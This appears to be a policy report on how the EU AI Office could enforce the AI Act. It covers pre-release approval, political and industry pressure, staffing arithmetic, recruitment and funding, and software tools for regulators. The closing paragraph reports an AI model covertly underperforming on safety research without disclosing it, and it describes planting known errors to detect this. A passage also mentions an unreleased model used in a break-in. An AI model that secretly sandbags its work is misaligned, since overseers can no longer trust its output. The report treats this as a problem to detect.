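Others can still sue a company where an AI office has no powers. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups are suing Musk's AI company, xAI, for allegedly powering a data centre in Mississippi with dozens of gas turbines it had no permit to run. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department moved to intervene on the company's side in July 2026.

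### Approval before release

A legislature could instead require developers to get permission before they release a model, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. The AI Now Institute argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its power over drug companies from its control over entry to the market.

Under the AI Act, the Commission must show that a developer broke the rules, and the developer can usually sell its model until then. If the developer needed approval before release, it would have to show that the model was safe enough, and each week it withheld test results would delay sales by a week. Its size and lawyers would then be much less useful for resisting the regulator.

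The main argument against approval is that people would wait longer for useful models, including those that find security flaws or help doctors. Officials may also become too cautious, because people will blame them for approving a model that does harm, while few will notice the benefits lost when a useful model arrives a year late. Large companies can bear the wait more easily than start-ups, so approval could also protect the leading developers from competition.

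Requiring approval would also make the same small office the bottleneck. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 32 new models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 2026. If each needed a deep review of 66 person-weeks, the reviews would take 2,112 person-weeks, but the 35-person office has only 770 a year for casework. It would approve about 12 models in the first year and leave 20 waiting. A model that joined the queue then would wait about 20 months and be out of date by the end.

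The office could come much closer to keeping up if the law required approval only for models within a factor of ten of the largest. Reviewing about 15 such models a year would take 990 person-weeks. Legislators could also let a developer go ahead if the office missed a deadline, but an overloaded office would then approve models without reviewing them, and developers could cause the overload by all applying in the same month.

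Approval before release would also have missed the unreleased model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. To prevent such incidents, a rule would have to apply before a developer used a model internally. The office would then receive more applications and would have to find out about models that nobody outside the company had seen.

In the United States, an approval office should also expect lawsuits over its powers. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises legislators to spell out what any new agency may decide. If they don't, the first developer refused permission will probably argue that the agency had no authority to refuse.

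The case for approval is strongest for a short list of the most capable models, because a mistake with one of them could do the most damage and a small staff could read all the applications.

### Pressure from governments

Even an office with a strong case may hesitate to use its powers if its own government fears the consequences. This weakens deterrence in the same way as poor detection. If officials find 5 percent of violations but are willing to punish only half of those, the fine has to exceed 40 times the gain to deter a company, instead of 20 times.

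The Commission is under pressure from the United States. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. X has appealed against its DSA fine, alleging serious procedural errors and bias, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X. A senior department official accused the Commission of overreach against American companies.

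Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that making such laws was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the case would not affect its wider relations with Washington, including talks on tariffs. But the Commission seems nervous about publicity. Alaphilippe (2026) complains in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that it announced its first DSA fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon, with no appearance by its president. The Commission then declined to publish the decision, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate, but a committee of the US House of Representatives published it as part of a campaign against the EU's rules.

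Two of the three companies fined under the DSA are Chinese, and X, the only American one, received the smallest fine. This is weak evidence of American influence, because there are only three cases and the violations differed. The Commission is also still pursuing American companies. On 3 December it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*.

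Pressure from Washington could be harder to resist in AI, since most of the leading developers are American. The AI Office also relies on the Commission to impose fines, and the Commission negotiates trade with Washington. A developer deciding whether to resist will consider how much the Commission wants a trade agreement as well as how strong the office's evidence is.

### Pressure from the industry

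Companies can also influence an office from within until it serves the industry more than the public, which economists call *regulatory capture*. The AI Now Institute cites the FDA as a warning. By one 2022 estimate, company fees fund 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money and reports back on whether it met its deadlines.

New York will also charge its large developers for their supervision. If about ten of them covered the whole $10.4 million budget, each would pay around $1 million. Fees need not lead to capture; the operators of American nuclear plants also pay for their inspectors. Capture becomes a danger when the companies that pay can bargain over what the inspectors do. Companies can also challenge the fees in court. Kroet reported that by March 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five cases over what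 the Commission charges for DSA supervision.

Officials who hope to work for a developer also have a reason not to upset it. The gap between regulating a company and joining it can be short. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA, though this does not prove that he favoured Pfizer while in office. A ban on such moves could reduce the temptation, but it would also put off some of the few experts an AI office is trying to hire.

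Capture is hardest to detect at the bottom of the pyramid, where the office and the company talk in private. If the AI Office settles nine cases out of ten through dialogue, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are giving way because they fear the next step or the office is accepting whatever they offer. The office could make this easier to judge by publishing how many cases ended at each step and what each company changed, which would take an official perhaps a few days a year.

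A small office also has to escalate to stronger measures from time to time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end on 2 February 2027.

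## How many staff would be enough, and where would they come from?

Critics of the AI Office agree that it is too small, and several have said how many staff it needs. Most of their figures fall between 150 and 200, but little public calculation supports them.

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called for over 200 staff in the office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Those units had 71 when enforcement began in August 2026. Voss compared the office with the UK institute, which had over 150 people and no law to enforce, and with the team of 200 that the Commission had promised for the Digital Services Act. These examples suggest that governments can assemble a team of that size, but not that the AI Act needs one. By August 2025 the UK institute had around 250 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Voss's method would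 have raised the target by two thirds in eight months, although the AI Act had not changed.

Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired work on the safety chapter of the code of practice, want 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the whole Act, according to the website GPAI Oversight. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. It found that planned staff and money looked inadequate for the coming enforcement work, Christoph reports. Eight think tanks also asked for 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the need at over 150 people for the most powerful models. Sources usually give these figures without a count of cases or hours.

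The Commission's own request is smaller and covers different work. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office supervise more AI systems, mainly those whose developers also built the underlying model. It estimated that this would take 53 full-time staff, 15 moved from other tasks and 38 newly hired, according to the financial statement in a document published by the Council of the EU. The statement lists the new tasks, from requesting source code to handling complaints, but doesn't give the number of systems or the hours per case. The Commission says it will count the systems later as a measure of progress.

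These 38 posts are probably the roughly 40 contract posts that Politis expects in the two enforcement teams during 2027. Nair reports in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* that the Commission was looking for technology specialists, legal officers and operations staff, with applications due in September. The Commission requested the posts so that it could supervise products such as chatbots rather than the models underneath, though the new staff may well monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, as Fortune (2026) says they will.

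If the office fills every post, the two teams will grow from 71 people to about 110. But if 53 of those work on AI systems, only 57 will be left for general-purpose models, fewer than now. The loss will be smaller if some of the 15 transferred staff come from other parts of the office.

### A target built from the work

An office can estimate how many staff it needs by listing a year's tasks and the time each takes. The table does this for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It uses the median forecast of 32 new models above the 10²⁵ threshold in 2026 and the 28 person-weeks that METR spent on one question at Anthropic. The time for reading documents and reports is a guess.

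| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating new models with systemic risk | 32 models, 28 person-weeks each | 896 |
| Contested cases | 2 at a time, 10 officials each | 880 |
| Checking the documents of all developers | 120 developers, 2 person-weeks each | 240 |
| Reading risk and incident reports | 12 developers, 1 person-week a month each | 144 |
| Total | | 2,160 |

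At 44 working weeks a year, this is 49 years of work for one person. If staff spend the other half of their time on guidance, complaints and meetings, as in the earlier examples, the office needs 98 people.

The time per evaluation is the least certain input, because the AI Office has barely begun to evaluate models under its new powers. The next table varies only this input.

| Time to evaluate one model | Total person-weeks a year | People needed |
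|---|---|---|
| 10 person-weeks | 1,584 | 72 |
| 28 person-weeks | 2,160 | 98 |
| 66 person-weeks | 3,376 | 153 |
| 100 person-weeks | 4,464 | 203 |

The 71 people in the two teams are almost exactly enough if each model takes ten person-weeks, but the office needs more than twice as many people if each takes 66. On the same assumptions, Pour Demain's target of 160 staff allows about 70 person-weeks per model, and Voss's target of 200 allows about 98. People who disagree about the right headcount may therefore be disagreeing about how thoroughly the office should test each model.

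Contested cases affect the total nearly as much. Each one adds 20 people, because it needs the work of ten full-time officials and staff spend half their time on casework. If OpenAI and Anthropic both settled quickly, the office would need 58 people instead of 98.

The office can also choose which models to evaluate. Touzet told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers that develop the most capable models. Spending 66 person-weeks on each of the 15 or so new models near the frontier would require about 102 people, close to the 98 needed to give all 32 models a shorter evaluation. The deeper evaluations are probably better if a short one cannot find the most dangerous faults.

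Counting only new releases leaves out the work of overseeing models after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which suits AI agents poorly because they act on their own and adapt. The paper considers occasional oversight inadequate for agents. If the office spent a week every quarter on each of the 77 models that the median forecast puts above the threshold by the end of 2026, it would need another 14 people, or fewer if developers had retired some of the models.

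The Commission's 53 people for AI systems and the 98 for models add up to 151, about 40 more than the two teams will have even if the office fills all its new posts. Some of the work overlaps, since an official who has evaluated a model already knows much about a chatbot built on it. The critics' targets are therefore plausible, but only if the office plans to evaluate most new models itself.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

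Another 40 people would not cost the EU much. The Commission's financial statement implies about €101,000 a year for each contract or seconded employee, so 40 would cost around €4 million a year. The EU's 2027 budget commits €199.7 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). It is harder to find 40 people who can do the work and will accept the terms.

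The AI Office's job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year. Hiring 40 more contract staff would cost €4 million, which would also be enough to raise the pay of 20 specialists by €200,000 each. The raises might be the better use of the money for work that only an expert can do, but the EU's rigid pay scales would make them difficult to offer.

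Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Senior posts can take far longer. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in March 2026. The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, by the end of July.

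Long vacancies leave an office with fewer staff even when its budget isn't cut. Suppose each specialist stays for three years and the office takes nine months to find a replacement. Each post is then empty for nine months out of every 45, so an office with 100 posts has 80 people at work on average. Filling vacancies in three months would raise the average to about 92 with the same number of posts.

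The pool of candidates is also small. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says there is an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says few Europeans have the right skills, and many of those who do move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Candidates for jobs involving classified information, for instance on cyberattacks or biological weapons, may have to wait longer while a government vets them for security clearance.

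The UK's institute avoids several of these problems. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates, and it accepts almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025. However, the institute can hire mostly researchers because it does not have to write legal decisions that survive in court. The AI Office does, so it also needs lawyers who understand the technology.

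Lower pay has not stopped the AI Office from recruiting good people. Its early hires included researchers from Google, Oxford and the British institute. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Some experts evidently prefer this work to a higher salary, and the office loses them unnecessarily if it takes six months to reply to applicants.

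### Taxpayers or developers

The AI Office competes for money with everything else in the EU budget. In February 2026, ministers from nine EU countries objected to the Commission's plan to spend about €1.4 billion on 2,500 new staff between 2028 and 2034, according to a Politico report summarised by the Bulgarian outlet Eurocom. The ministers said governments were having to cut their own spending, often at the Commission's request. Most of the new staff would not work on AI, but a general limit on hiring would also affect the AI Office.

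A regulator's budget can also shrink in real terms when it is frozen. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose work includes discrimination by AI systems, has received £17.1 million a year since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee that the freeze amounts to a 35 percent cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators who gave evidence said they had most of the legal powers they needed but too little money, which leaves much of their enforcement reactive.

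New York will instead charge its large developers for supervision, and the EU could do the same. At €101,000 each, 160 people would cost about €16 million a year, or €1.3 million for each of 12 developers. That would be a negligible expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but a significant one for a start-up, so a fee based on revenue would be fairer than an equal share. The Commission's 2025 proposal includes fees only for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems before sale. It pays for the 38 new staff from Digital Europe, a technology funding programme, partly by moving money from the programme's AI spending.

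Fees grow with the work. If the law charged €500,000 for each new model above the threshold, 32 models would pay for the 160 people, and 48 would pay for 240. But the income would fall if developers released fewer models, which would give the office a financial reason to want more releases. A yearly charge on each developer, which the legislature sets by formula, avoids most of that problem. It also leaves companies less to bargain over than the American drug regulator's fees do.

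Neither funding source changes the EU's pay scales or citizenship rule. Even with ample income from fees, the office would still lose specialists who receive company offers while waiting for its hiring decision.

### What software already does for regulators

Financial regulators have the same shortage on a larger scale. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority oversees the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to check another 60,000 businesses for compliance with money-laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation oversees about 2,755 banks and conducted about 825 consumer compliance examinations in 2025, so it examined at most about 30 percent of them that year.

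The British authority plans to use generative AI to sort the information that firms send in. It is also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" that would look for signs of abuse in wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day. No staff could read that much data, so the software would let the authority check more as well as save time. Human supervisors would still judge the cases.

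American agencies have used simpler tools for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes two at the Securities and Exchange Commission. One is trained on past cases to flag company filings that may be misleading, and the other looks for insider trading by comparing traders who made money with those who lost it. The Environmental Protection Agency tested a program that chose which sites to inspect for breaches of hazardous-waste law, and detection of violations improved by 47 percent. To get the same improvement by hiring, the agency would need 47 percent more inspectors, assuming each found violations at the old rate.

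Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, but it does not necessarily represent the conference's views. He welcomes such experiments but wants agencies to publish what they use, audit the results and abandon tools that fail. He also warns that a program trained on old cases may miss new kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Office has no finished cases on which to train such a program.

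A small regulator could start with rules that a program can check. The AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and text, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems that were on the market before August. A program could request 1,000 images from every well-known image generator each night and check them for the marks. One or two officials could cover hundreds of products this way, and companies could not prepare for an inspection.

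### Machine-checked compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people will not be able to check AI systems by hand, because a system may combine dozens of models and change before the check is finished. They propose automating the work with a two-part program. An "Inspector" continually compares information about a system with the law and identifies any breach, such as a faulty set of training data. A "Mechanic" then tries to repair the fault, and the Inspector checks again.

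Marino and Lane have set out what such a program should do and how to test it, but have not built one. It would mainly help developers, for whom complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of a system's cost, by one estimate. A regulator could also run the Inspector or require developers to submit the results, which would bring coverage close to 100 percent all year round.

The chance of finding a violation would still depend on the information the Inspector receives. Marino and Lane are most worried about false findings of compliance, which can happen when the program lacks a relevant fact or has outdated information. They also note that nobody has solved the problem of confirming information from an untrusted source without direct access to what it describes. An Inspector that reads only a developer's account of its own tests will miss the same lies as an official reading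 that account.

Reading documents and reports takes up 384 of the 2,160 person-weeks in the workload estimate. If software did all of that reading, the office would need 81 people instead of 98. If it also halved the time for each evaluation, for example by running the tests and drafting the results, the office would need about 60. Contested cases would then take up two thirds of the remaining casework. In those cases, software can search the evidence, but officials still have to hear the company's defence and justify the decision.

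### What officials still have to check

False alarms use up some of the time that software saves. Suppose a national authority receives 10,000 documents a year about high-risk AI systems, and 2 percent of them conceal a violation. A program that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 670 documents, 180 of them correctly. If an official needs two days to review each document, the flagged ones would occupy six people for a year, compared with 91 people to read everything. If the program wrongly flagged 20 percent instead, the work would take 19 people. The program would miss 20 violations either way, so the authority should also read a random sample of unflagged documents to learn what kinds of violation it misses.

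A company also has a right to know why an agency is acting against it and to respond. Karanicolas points out that American courts can overturn a decision they find arbitrary, so an agency that cannot explain its software's output risks losing in court. Contractors may make the output harder to explain by claiming that the software is a trade secret. Having an official approve each result is not always a safeguard, because the review can become a formality. An agency is safer if it uses the software only to choose where officials look first, and requires evidence of the violation that would stand up without the software's score.

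Companies may also learn to write documents that the program doesn't flag. An employee or contractor who knows what it flags could sell that knowledge. Agencies can change the program regularly or add some randomness, but this makes its decisions harder to explain. An office should also keep choosing some reviews by hand or by lot, so that documents the program passes may still be reviewed.

Unlike a factory inspectorate, an AI office also has to regulate the companies that make the most capable models for reading filings and testing other models. If the office sends confidential evidence about one developer to another developer's model, it has to trust the second developer with that evidence. The supplier could also change or withdraw the model in the middle of a case. The office can reduce these risks by running a model on its own computers, even a somewhat less capable one, and by giving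 important documents to models from two competing companies.

The model may also do the work badly without anyone noticing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An office can check for this by planting known errors in the documents it gives the model. If the model finds 45 of 50, the office can estimate q for that kind of error. The office should plant some of the errors in documents about the model's own maker, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.
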